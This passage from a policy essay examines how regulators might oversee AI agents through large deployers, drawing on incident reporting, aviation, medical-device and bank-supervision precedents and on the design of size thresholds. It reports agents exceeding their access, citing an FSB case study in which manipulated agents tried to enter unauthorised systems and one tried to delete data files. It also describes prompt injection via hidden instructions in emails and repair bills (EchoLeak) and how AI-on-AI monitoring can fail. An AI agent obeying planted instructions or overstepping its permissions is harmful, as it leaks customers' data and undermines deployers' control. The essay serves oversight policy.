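Several of these could contribute to one leak. The claims agent might have overlooked the auditor's address in its instructions, an error of observation. Or it might have read the address correctly and then followed a hidden instruction in a repair bill. The insurer would see the same email in its outbox either way, but would need a different fix for each problem.

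To tell them apart, investigators need activity logs, documents about the system and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues mostly address developers and deployers together, but in the insurer's case three companies would each hold part of the evidence.

| What the investigator asks | Useful evidence | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| What did staff ask the agent to do? | The request and the insurer's own instructions | Insurer |
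| Did a repair bill contain a hidden instruction? | The documents the agent read | Insurer |
| Could the agent write to any address? | Its permissions and the email system's records | Insurer |
| Did the product remove a warning before the model could read it? | Logs from the code around the model | Software company |
| How did the model arrive at that address? | Its reasoning trace, the text it generated while working on the task | Developer, and perhaps the software company |
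| Had the model recently changed? | The exact version and a record of changes | Developer |

The insurer could answer the first three questions itself, which is a good argument for requiring deployers to report. But it might have to guess at the rest. Even a complete reasoning trace might not answer them, because such traces are not always reliable.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak to show how much a public account can leave out. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public notices described the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a legitimate request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

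EchoLeak also shows that warnings about security flaws already reach other companies. Security researchers have established ways to report a flaw before criminals use it, and the flaw then gets a public reference number that other companies can look up. When an agent picks the wrong address by mistake, there is no attacker and perhaps no security flaw, so the incident may not fit that system.

Evidence can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. If the repairer mentioned the file to the insurer six weeks later, the developer might already have deleted its record. Developers also agree to keep no data for some approved customers. These agreements protect privacy, and large insurers and banks have good reasons to want them, but they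 can leave a developer with no record of the most important incidents.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full records for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary or where mistakes are more likely or more serious. They suggest that reports could include edited logs and that investigators could request more. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. An insurer that quickly rewrites its agent's instructions to prevent another leak could destroy evidence, so it should save a copy of the old instructions first.

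### Why hospitals under-report medical devices

American hospitals have had a duty much like the one in Article 26 since the 1990s. A hospital did not design the heart pump it uses, just as an insurer did not train the model in its agent, but the hospital is usually the first to see when the pump harms a patient.

Under federal rules, a hospital has ten working days to report that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must report a death to both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer. It reports a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to make its own report to the FDA. The hospital may, but does not have to, report a malfunction that harmed no one.

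In 1986, Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress made hospitals report deaths and serious injuries involving devices in 1990, but the requirement did not solve the problem. After contaminated endoscopes spread infections and a surgical tool spread undetected cancers, the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals in December 2015. It found that some had not reported deaths or serious injuries, and that staff often did not know the rules or had not been trained in them. The FDA believed these hospitals were not unusual.

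Many harmful events do not even reach a hospital's own managers. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital staff entered only 14% of the harm suffered by Medicare patients into internal reporting systems. The estimate covered all harm, not just harm from devices. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought the event was something to report.

Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain this, because federal law generally bars the use of a hospital's device reports as evidence in private lawsuits. Some problems seem to go unreported because staff fix them and carry on working. A nurse replaces a faulty pump and moves on to the next patient, much as a claims handler might correct the agent's mistake and settle the next claim.

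A large deployer of agents has one advantage over a hospital, which is that its systems can automatically record every blocked email and reversed payment without a busy employee filling in a form. Someone still has to recognise that 40 reversed payments have the same cause. If the payments look normal, as they would if the agent wrongly refused claims from one district, there may be nothing to record.

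### Confidential reports in aviation

In the United States, an airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can voluntarily report near misses and other less serious events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

One accident in particular led to this system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. The insurer with the blocked email is in much the same position as United.

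The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first collected reports itself, but many pilots were reluctant to file them because the FAA also punishes pilots. NASA, which has no power to punish them, now collects the reports and removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

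These reports are voluntary, so they can't show how common a problem is, but they can show that it exists, which is often enough for a warning. For agents, a neutral body could receive a report from an insurer, remove the insurer's name and alert other companies that use the same product. Keeping the insurer anonymous may be harder than in aviation, because if only two insurers use a particular agent, each will know who sent the report.

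A pilot also reports what they experienced and is personally protected for doing so. The insurer's near miss may have no human witness, and the company controls the logs, so a reporting scheme for AI would have to accept reports from companies as well as individuals. Regulators may be less willing to waive a penalty for a large company than for a pilot who admits an honest mistake.

### Why a large company may keep quiet

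A company that reports harm caused by its own agent pays most of the cost of reporting, while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose the insurer discovers that its agent has wrongly refused claims, and that customers are unlikely to notice. Reporting this publicly would cost it €2 million in legal fees and lost business. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the regulator will find out, in which case the insurer would pay the same €2 million plus a fine. The fine would have to exceed €18 million for reporting to have the lower expected cost.

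The law already allows fines of that size for some failures to report. Under the GDPR, failing to notify the authority of a data breach can cost a company up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An insurer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €200 million. But actual fines can be far lower. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the travel company Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late.

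The table shows the insurer's average costs if the regulator imposed a fine of that size.

| | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | €2 million | €247,500 |
| Confidential report | €200,000 | €247,500 |

Under these assumptions, a modest fine is enough to encourage reporting once the company can report in confidence. But customers whose claims were refused still need their money, and anyone whose bank details leaked needs to know. A regulator could require the insurer to tell and compensate them while keeping the insurer's technical report out of the public record. Near misses are easier to keep confidential because there are no victims to inform.

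Penalties for individuals can also affect whether a company discloses harm. Uber hid the theft of data on 57 million people for about a year after discovering it in late 2016. The company later paid $148 million to settle with American states, and a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation. Prosecuting individuals may deter executives who would treat a corporate fine as a business expense. But if junior staff fear punishment for the original mistake, they may hide it from the executives.

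Large companies find it harder to keep secrets because more people know them, as Amazon's case suggests. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but only at frontier developers. EU law also protects workers at other companies if they report breaches of the AI Act or data protection law. An employee who wanted to warn other insurers about the blocked email might not be protected, because the near miss may not have broken any law.

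## What does bank supervision show about overseeing large users?

Bank supervision is the closest precedent for overseeing AI agents through large deployers. For decades, banks have used models to estimate which borrowers will default, how much a trading desk could lose and which payments are likely to be fraudulent. Supervisors mostly check these models through the banks that use them, even when another company built them. They can also send examiners to look for problems instead of waiting for banks to report them.

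### How supervisors check a bank's models

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan. The model has an entry in the bank's model inventory, which should hold enough information for the bank to understand the risks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to give most attention to models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes, such as meeting regulatory requirements. An examiner can use the same criteria to choose which models in the inventory to look at.

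The bank normally validates the model before first using it. Specialists examine its design and data, and later compare its predictions with what happened. If it predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 320 did, the bank would have to find out why, and perhaps adjust or replace the model. The Federal Reserve wants these specialists to provide "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get the model changed.

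Examiners seldom rebuild a bank's models. They mostly check whether the bank's own specialists did their job, so a small team can supervise a bank with hundreds of models. At the largest American banks, some examiners work on site all year. They can question staff and read almost any internal record, and most of what they find is confidential by law.

Supervisors can also do more than ask for improvements. In 2018, after staff at Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets. The limit lasted until June 2025. A bank that knows this can happen has good reason to take an examiner's smaller requests seriously.

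The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The supplier may withhold its code or data, but the Federal Reserve still advises the bank to learn how the model works, test it and monitor its results.

### Why the American guidance leaves out agents

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models known as SR 11-7. American banks followed it until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the booklet on models in its examiners' handbook, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

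Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year. The frequency now depends on the model and its use, and the agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also promise not to criticise a bank just for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices.

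SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore applies to a statistical model that scores mortgage applicants but not to an agent that reads the score, checks the applicant's documents and approves the loan, even though the agent has more power over the outcome. The agencies still expect the bank to use its general risk management to determine what controls the agent needs.

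Many people see this as a retreat. The OCC (2026) presented the new guidance as part of its effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out for themselves many of the concerns about agents. It cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps.

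Others think the agencies were right not to set rules too early. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that they left agents out because the technology is changing too quickly for any fixed framework. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, argues in *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) that the industry has a chance to influence what comes next. The promise not to criticise is also a smaller concession than it looks, because the agencies already adopted a rule in 2021 that guidance does not bind banks.

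Ordinary validation fits agents badly. Suppose a bank needs two months to validate an agent, and the developer replaces the underlying model every three months. If the bank adopts each new version at once, it will be using an unvalidated version two-thirds of the time. If the bank also started using a credit model two months before validation was complete, but kept that model unchanged for three years, it would be using an unvalidated model less than 6% of the time.

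This is a good reason not to write detailed validation rules yet, but a weaker reason to set no specific expectations for agents at all. An inventory of agents would be useful however the technology changed. Examiners can still object to a dangerous agent, but they have no agreed description of a proper check.

In April the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. It is unclear whether they have published it. Five American agencies had already made a similar request in 2021, the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so a new one might not lead to new guidance soon.

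### International advice on agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has dealt with agents more directly. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. Four apply to the whole firm and cover its strategy, division of responsibilities, risk management and ability to adapt. Six apply to each AI system over its life and cover assessing its risks, choosing the technology, managing data, explaining results, testing performance and providing human oversight. The last two cover cyber security and outside suppliers.

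The FSB's consultation report calls these practices a menu, not an international standard. It suggests more robust practices for firms that are large, complex and closely connected to others, and for AI in critical functions. A small firm could adapt the practices or use only the relevant ones. The FSB (2026) also notes that it did not design the practices to address recent risks from the most advanced models, though some would help.

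In the draft, the FSB warned that agents might depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Stephen T, an individual respondent to the consultation, quotes the draft's warning that overriding an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible". For agents that move money, the FSB proposed human approval or two authorisations above a set value, restricted access to payment systems and a record of every transaction.

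The FSB also suggested that firms use one AI system to check another, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. This could help where there are too many decisions for people to review, but only if the checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose the claims agent makes ten wrong payments a day, and a second system normally catches eight. If all ten came from a kind of bill that both systems misread, the second would catch none.

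The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. It kept the 12 practices and their voluntary status, but strengthened its advice on agents. It now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to supervise agents more intensively in higher-risk uses. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB also revised its advice on documentation, transparency and suppliers. In one of the report's case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

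The draft suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the FSB removed this idea. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it now wants firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This seems right. A claims handler told to settle claims quickly will usually understand that this doesn't mean paying forged bills, and can lose their job for paying them. Firms can't safely assume that an agent will understand this or face a comparable penalty.

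Voluntary advice can affect banks if supervisors adopt it. Skadden, an American law firm, expects this to happen in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) and recommends that firms keep a central AI inventory. But examiners need something they can check. Stephen T asked the FSB to turn its broad aims into "an examinable control", for example by calling for firms to test that they can deactivate an agent. An examiner could ask to see the result of such a test, while firms and examiners could argue much more about what counts as "appropriate oversight".

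Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that advice to individual firms cannot deal with risks that appear only when many firms act together. It points to October 2025, when simultaneous automated selling of cryptocurrencies set off about $19.3 billion in forced sales and wiped out about 1.6 million accounts within an hour, with no single company accountable. A supervisor with access to many banks could look for shared weaknesses before a crash, but only if it compared the banks as well as examining each one.

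### Personal responsibility in Britain

British regulators can hold an individual executive responsible as well as the company. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, regulators can penalise the manager, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

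In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a supplier in the same corporate group. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready.

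The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent. If a British insurer let an untested agent pay claims, the responsible executive could not simply blame the software company. Judging whether the executive acted reasonably is harder if they ordered careful tests and the agent then failed in a way nobody had foreseen. A strict standard could discourage companies from using helpful agents, but executives could meet a lenient one with paperwork.

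In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what it expects of the senior managers responsible. It also recommended stress tests to show how firms would cope with a shock caused by AI.

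The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the regulator's supervisory work. A useful by-product of supervision is that an insurer can learn from a rival's mistake without knowing which rival made it, much as pilots learn from NASA's anonymous reports.

### From the bank back to its suppliers

The Treasury Committee also wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud suppliers as "critical third parties". A 2023 law lets the Treasury do this when a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of Britain's financial system. Regulators can then set standards for the supplier's services to financial firms, require tests and incident reports, and investigate the supplier directly. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any supplier.

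The EU has moved faster under DORA. In November 2025, European regulators designated 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In the United States, a 1962 law lets bank supervisors examine some services that other companies provide to banks.

So even in banking, where supervisors have unusual power over the user, legislators decided that supervisors also needed some power over suppliers. The banks are still useful, because regulators can use their records to identify which suppliers to examine.

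However, these powers are meant to keep financial services running, so they cover only part of what a developer does. A regulator could ask whether a developer had a plan to restore its model after a failure, but it would have much less basis for inspecting an unreleased model that no bank used, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

### Has model supervision reduced losses?

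There is little evidence that supervising banks' models prevents losses. No well-known study isolates its effect. This is hard to do because banks that manage their models well probably manage other risks well too, and losses that were avoided can't be observed.

The best evidence concerns bank supervision in general. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared American banks of similar size that got different amounts of attention from supervisors. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors in each tend to concentrate on its largest banks, so a medium-sized bank gets more attention in a district with few big banks. The banks that got more attention had safer loans and less volatile earnings, but did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

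This is encouraging for a plan to concentrate oversight on large deployers. But examiners review the whole bank, including its loans and managers, so the study does not show how much of the benefit came from checking models.

Evidence about models themselves is less favourable. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks that had their supervisor's approval to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Lower risk estimates meant lower requirements. The banks systematically underestimated the risk of their loans, and did so more when they had more to gain. They also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their models estimated.

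JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses show that a faulty model can get past both a bank's own checks and its supervisor. In January 2012, a group of traders exceeded a limit on how much they could expect to lose on a bad day. The bank then introduced a new model that roughly halved the estimated loss, which put the group back within its limit. The bank's investigators later found that staff had been copying numbers between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half as large as it should have been.

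The group went on to lose at least $6.2 billion. The model understated the risk of the trades, though it did not choose them. The bank's own reviewers had approved the model, SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, and dozens of OCC examiners were assigned to the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank did something similar in 2022. When its model showed too much risk from rising interest rates, the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. It failed in March 2023, with 31 supervisory findings still unresolved. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them in time.

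A deployer could manipulate its checks on agents in the same way. If the insurer had a limit of ten wrong payments a day, a manager who was over the limit could narrow the definition of "wrong". An examiner would need to review both the results and any changes the insurer had made to its tests.

### What other industries lack

Most large deployers are not banks, and their regulators have much weaker powers than bank supervisors. The table compares a large American bank with two other kinds of company.

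| | Large bank | Hospital | Online retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a licence for its main business | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Outside inspection | All year | Every few years, and after serious complaints | Only on particular subjects, such as workplace safety |
| Inspectors' access to internal records | Almost everything | Mainly records about care | Usually limited to an investigation |
| Regulator can stop an activity | Yes | Yes, and can also withdraw public funding | Usually only for a specific breach of the law |

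Banks accept this intrusion partly because the government insures their deposits and the central bank can lend to them in an emergency. A retailer gets no such support, so it would have more reason to object to resident examiners.

Some of what banks do would still be easy to copy. A law could require any large company to keep an inventory of its agents, have someone independent test the most powerful ones, and name an executive responsible for them. But if nobody inspected the results, some companies would neglect these duties, as some American hospitals neglected their duty to report injuries from medical devices.

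Inspection would not have to be expensive for the companies. If a regulator assigned ten examiners to each of 50 large deployers, at $250,000 per examiner a year, the total would be $125 million a year, or $2.5 million per company. The regulator could charge the companies for this, as the OCC charges banks. Finding 500 people who understand both agents and the businesses that use them would be harder. APRA found that many Australian banks and insurers lacked such people in their own risk teams.

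A regulator outside finance would also need a broader definition of risk. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", such as losses, errors in financial statements and flawed decisions. That definition suits a supervisor that wants to keep banks solvent, but it would leave out many harms to people outside the company, such as drivers whose claims the agent wrongly refused.

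## Where would the line for a large deployer be drawn, and how would firms respond?

A regulator would have to decide which companies to include before it could assign examiners to 50 large deployers. It could choose them by size, by how much AI they use, or by what their agents can do to other people. Under any of these criteria, some companies would have a reason to stay just below the cutoff.

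Bommasani and colleagues want a company's obligations to be proportional to the risk it creates. This is hard to achieve with a single number, because the easiest figures to check, such as the number of employees, are a poor guide to a company's agents, and only the company holds the records with the figures most closely tied to risk.

| Measure | Who holds the figure | How a company could stay below the line | Whom it would miss |
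|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Tax and payroll authorities | Replace staff with agents or contractors | A small firm that runs powerful agents |
| Revenue | Tax authorities | Split into several companies | A start-up with heavy use and few sales |
| Spending on AI | The company and its suppliers | Switch to cheaper models | A company that runs a free open-weight model |
| Tokens | Each developer, for its own models | Run some models on its own computers | An agent that writes little but pays out a lot |
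| Number of agents | The company | Combine several agents into one | A company with one very powerful agent |
| Agents' permissions | The company | Add a human approval that means little | Harms the test does not measure, such as biased refusals |
| How critical the service is | The industry's regulator | Dispute the regulator's decision | A retailer that unfairly rejects job applicants |

The number of employees is likely to become a worse guide to which companies are large deployers as agents improve. Walker (2026) reports in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* that start-ups built around AI are growing with fewer staff and moving spending from payroll to tokens. If a company with 600 employees replaced 150 of them with agents, it would drop below a 500-employee line just as its agents took over more of its work.

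A company's measured spending on AI depends on which costs are counted. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked executives to include hardware, staff training and IT support. The payments company Ramp counts subscriptions, tokens and computing infrastructure, according to TechInformed. Spending $5 million on training staff to use agents could therefore put a company above the line under the first definition but not the second.

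Tokens measure use more directly, but much of that use may involve little autonomy. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does, and concludes that people still direct most of their AI use. The pattern is not conclusive, because even a fully autonomous agent handling car insurance claims would have less to do on a Sunday if fewer drivers made claims. Still, a token threshold would probably catch many companies whose staff use AI mainly to write a lot.

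A line based on what agents are permitted to do would track the risk more closely. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how much agency an AI system has so that regulators could set enforceable maximum levels, much like emission standards. There is no agreed way to measure agency yet. A simpler test could cover any company whose agents can pay out more than $1 million a day without human approval. The insurer's claims agent, which can pay out $50 million, would far exceed that limit. But the insurer might try to avoid the rule by having one employee approve each day's payments with a single click, so the rule would need to define what counts as real approval.

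### Three lines that already exist

The American guidance on bank models sets a soft threshold of $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC, the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models, so a bank with $29 billion can't be sure that its size exempts it. A similar rule for agents would let a regulator include a small firm that deploys powerful agents. The drawback is that firms below the threshold would be unsure whether the rule covered them, which would matter more if the rule were binding.

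New York's RAISE Act uses a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to identify large frontier developers. The threshold works because very few companies train frontier models. If it applied to deployers, it would cover far more than 1,000 American companies, since even the thousandth-largest has revenue of roughly $2 billion. A regulator would need a second condition, such as one based on what a company's agents are allowed to do.

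The EU classes an online platform as very large once it reaches 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, and it can adjust the number if the population changes. Platforms publish their own figures, which can lead to disputes about which users count. The fashion retailer Zalando reported about 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million counted, because many purchases were from Zalando itself rather than from other sellers on its site. In 2025 the EU's General Court rejected this argument, because Zalando could not show which users had seen only its own products.

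Similarly, an insurer could argue that its agent "affected" only the customers whose claims it decided alone, not those whose files it prepared for staff. The threshold would also have to be much lower for deployers, because an insurer with ten million customers would be well below the EU's line even if an agent handled every claim.

### How much use would a size threshold cover?

Even with a perfect measure of use, a regulator would reach only the share of use that the covered companies account for. Economists often describe very unequal sizes, such as those of firms or cities, with a Pareto distribution. One number, α, determines how unequal the sizes are, and a lower α means that the largest firms account for more of the total. For any α above 1, the top fraction p of firms holds this share:

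share = p^(1 − 1/α)

If α is 2, for example, a firm that just makes the top 1% uses ten times as much as the smallest user. The average firm in the top 1% also uses ten times as much as the average firm overall, so the top 1% accounts for 10% of all use (1% × 10).

The table applies the formula to an invented population of 100,000 companies that use agents.

| α | Top 10% (10,000 companies) | Top 1% (1,000 companies) | Top 50 companies |
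|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 8% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 2% |

These values of α are illustrative, and nobody has published the data needed to estimate the true one. The case for targeting large firms depends on that unknown value. If α is close to 1.16, a regulator could reach about a third of all use through 50 companies, but if it is close to 2, those companies would account for very little use.

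Limited evidence suggests that use is very concentrated. OpenAI reported in late 2025 that more than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens, and that nearly 200 had exceeded 1 trillion. Raising the line a hundredfold cut the number of organisations above it by a factor of about 45. In a Pareto distribution, this would imply an α of about 0.83 (ln 45 ÷ ln 100). The formula for shares does not apply when α is below 1, but in practice a few giant customers would account for most of the use.

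However, this is weak evidence about deployers because it relies on two points from one developer. Some of the 200 organisations may also sell AI products to other companies, as Anthropic's two largest customers may.

Spending is very uneven too. Barrero and colleagues found that more than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. When they capped the most extreme 1% of answers, the average fell by a third, from $3,108 to $2,068. These are amounts per employee, so they do not show the largest spenders' share of total spending.

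### What happens as agents spread

Agents are likely to spread to smaller companies, and coverage would then fall. Suppose α is 1.16 today and the top 1,000 companies account for 53% of all agent use. If their use doubles over a few years while everyone else's grows sixfold, their share would fall to 27%.

The regulator could lower the line to restore its coverage, but this quickly becomes impractical. If α rose from 1.16 to 1.5, the top 1% of companies would hold 22% instead of 53%. To get back to 53%, the regulator would have to cover the top 15%, or about 15,000 companies instead of 1,000.

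Smaller firms starting to use AI would also cause the fall in industry concentration that Firooz and colleagues predict, though their model concerns sales, not agents. A line based on adoption alone would already fail to identify large deployers, because more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

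A fixed token line has the opposite problem, because it covers more companies every month. Chatterji and colleagues found that total output from ChatGPT Enterprise grew sevenfold in nine months. A company that started at 1.5 billion tokens a month and grew at that rate would pass a line of 10 billion nine months later, even if its agents had gained no new capabilities.

Growth in AI spending is hard to predict. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reports that spending per employee at the top 1% of firms rose 14.1% in a single month, which would multiply it almost fivefold if it continued for a year. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that total AI spending rose only 1.65% in October, or about 22% a year at that rate.

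The regulator could avoid frequent updates by covering the 50 heaviest users, whatever their totals. But it would need figures from every plausible candidate to rank them, and a company would not know in advance whether it was covered. Ramp also found that the heaviest spenders buy from several AI suppliers, so no single supplier could produce the ranking.

### Small firms with powerful agents

A small company can use more AI than a large one. The top 1% of firms in Ramp's data spend $7,449 per employee a month on AI, while the median firm spends $11.38. A firm with 40 employees would spend about $3.6 million a year at the top rate, while a firm with 10,000 employees would spend about $1.4 million at the median rate. A threshold of 250 employees would cover only the larger firm.

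Small firms can also have the same legal duties as large ones, with far fewer people to meet them. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and the same statutory obligations as a global bank. It has no security team, and a compliance consultant comes in two days a month. If its agent sent marketing messages to clients who had not consented, a regulator that oversees only large deployers would have no reason to notice.

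The researchers built a test version of such a firm's systems and gave an agent a routine task involving messages to clients. They then pressured it in ordinary ways, as a manager might. When its configuration stated the purpose of its work, the agent found every ambiguity they had planted in the records and refused six requests in a row for a longer list of recipients.

This evidence comes from only one simulated workplace, but it suggests that some useful precautions take almost no effort. A law could require every company to write down what each of its agents is for, but send examiners to only some companies.

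### How French firms stay below 50 workers

The best evidence on how companies react to a size threshold comes from France, where many labour laws take effect once a firm has 50 workers. At that size a firm must, among other things, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and report in detail on its employment contracts every month. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

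*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that many manufacturers had 49 workers and far fewer had 50. About 12% of firms with 49 workers had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 workers and 2% of those with 52.

To estimate the cost of the rules, Garicano and colleagues worked out how many firms of each size there would be without them. Firm sizes normally follow a Pareto distribution. Compared with that distribution, France has too many firms just below 50 employees, too few just above, and fewer than expected at every larger size. The shortfall at larger sizes shows that the rules also hold back firms far above the line. The cost is equivalent to a tax of about 2.3% on labour.

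They estimate the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The larger figure is mostly due to unemployment, because French wages do not fall enough to offset the cost of the rules. Neither figure includes wider benefits, such as savings in public healthcare if the safety committees prevent accidents. Workers and large firms lose, while small firms gain because they can hire at lower wages without having to follow the rules.

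Firms just below the line found other ways to grow. Their employees worked about 3.6% more hours a year than expected, and investment per worker was unusually high around the threshold. This is a reason not to base a line for AI agents on the number of employees. To stay below a 250-worker line, a company with 249 workers could buy more agents instead of hiring, so a rule meant to control agents would encourage their use.

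### How companies could avoid an agent threshold

A company could also split into subsidiaries to stay below the line. Garicano and colleagues found that the pattern of French firms stopping at 49 workers was weaker when they added up the workers in each group's subsidiaries, which suggests that some groups did split. Splitting cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because independent firms also stopped at 49. A regulator of agents could count the whole group, as California's law on frontier developers does with revenue.

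Franchises would be harder to count. A restaurant chain might have 2,000 separately owned branches that all set staff hours with an agent the chain chose. Each branch would be a small deployer, and the chain itself might use very little AI.

Outsourcing has a similar effect. If the insurer paid a contractor to settle its claims with the contractor's own agents, the insurer's token use would fall to almost nothing. The regulator could attribute the contractor's use to the insurer, or supervise the contractor. If the contractor worked for 20 insurers, it would be a large deployer itself, and supervising it might be easier than supervising all 20.

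Some companies would adopt agents more slowly. Suppose oversight costs $2.5 million a year for each company that spends more than $10 million on AI. A company that spends $9.9 million would not add a $200,000 agent unless it expected to gain more than $2.5 million from crossing the line. The delay could be useful if the company was not ready to control the agent, but the rule would delay a harmless agent just as much. Duties that increased gradually with use would reduce this problem.

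How much avoidance matters also depends on α. The table shows how many covered companies could escape coverage by cutting their use by a sixth or less.

| α | Share of covered companies close to the line | Their share of covered use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 19% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% |

If use is highly concentrated, nearly a fifth of the covered companies could escape oversight and the regulator would lose only 3% of the use it covered. A company 50 times over the line is unlikely to give up most of its agents to avoid an inspection. Avoidance is therefore a bigger problem when use is less concentrated, which is also when targeting large firms would achieve less.

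### Could regulation strengthen the largest companies?

Rules can favour large companies even when they have no size threshold. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied what happened when the EU began to enforce the GDPR in May 2018. Throughout that year, they visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing to browse from France, and recorded which outside suppliers each site used for services such as advertising, video and counting visitors.

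A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so the market for these services became 17% more concentrated, mainly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large suppliers because they offer better products or lower legal risk.

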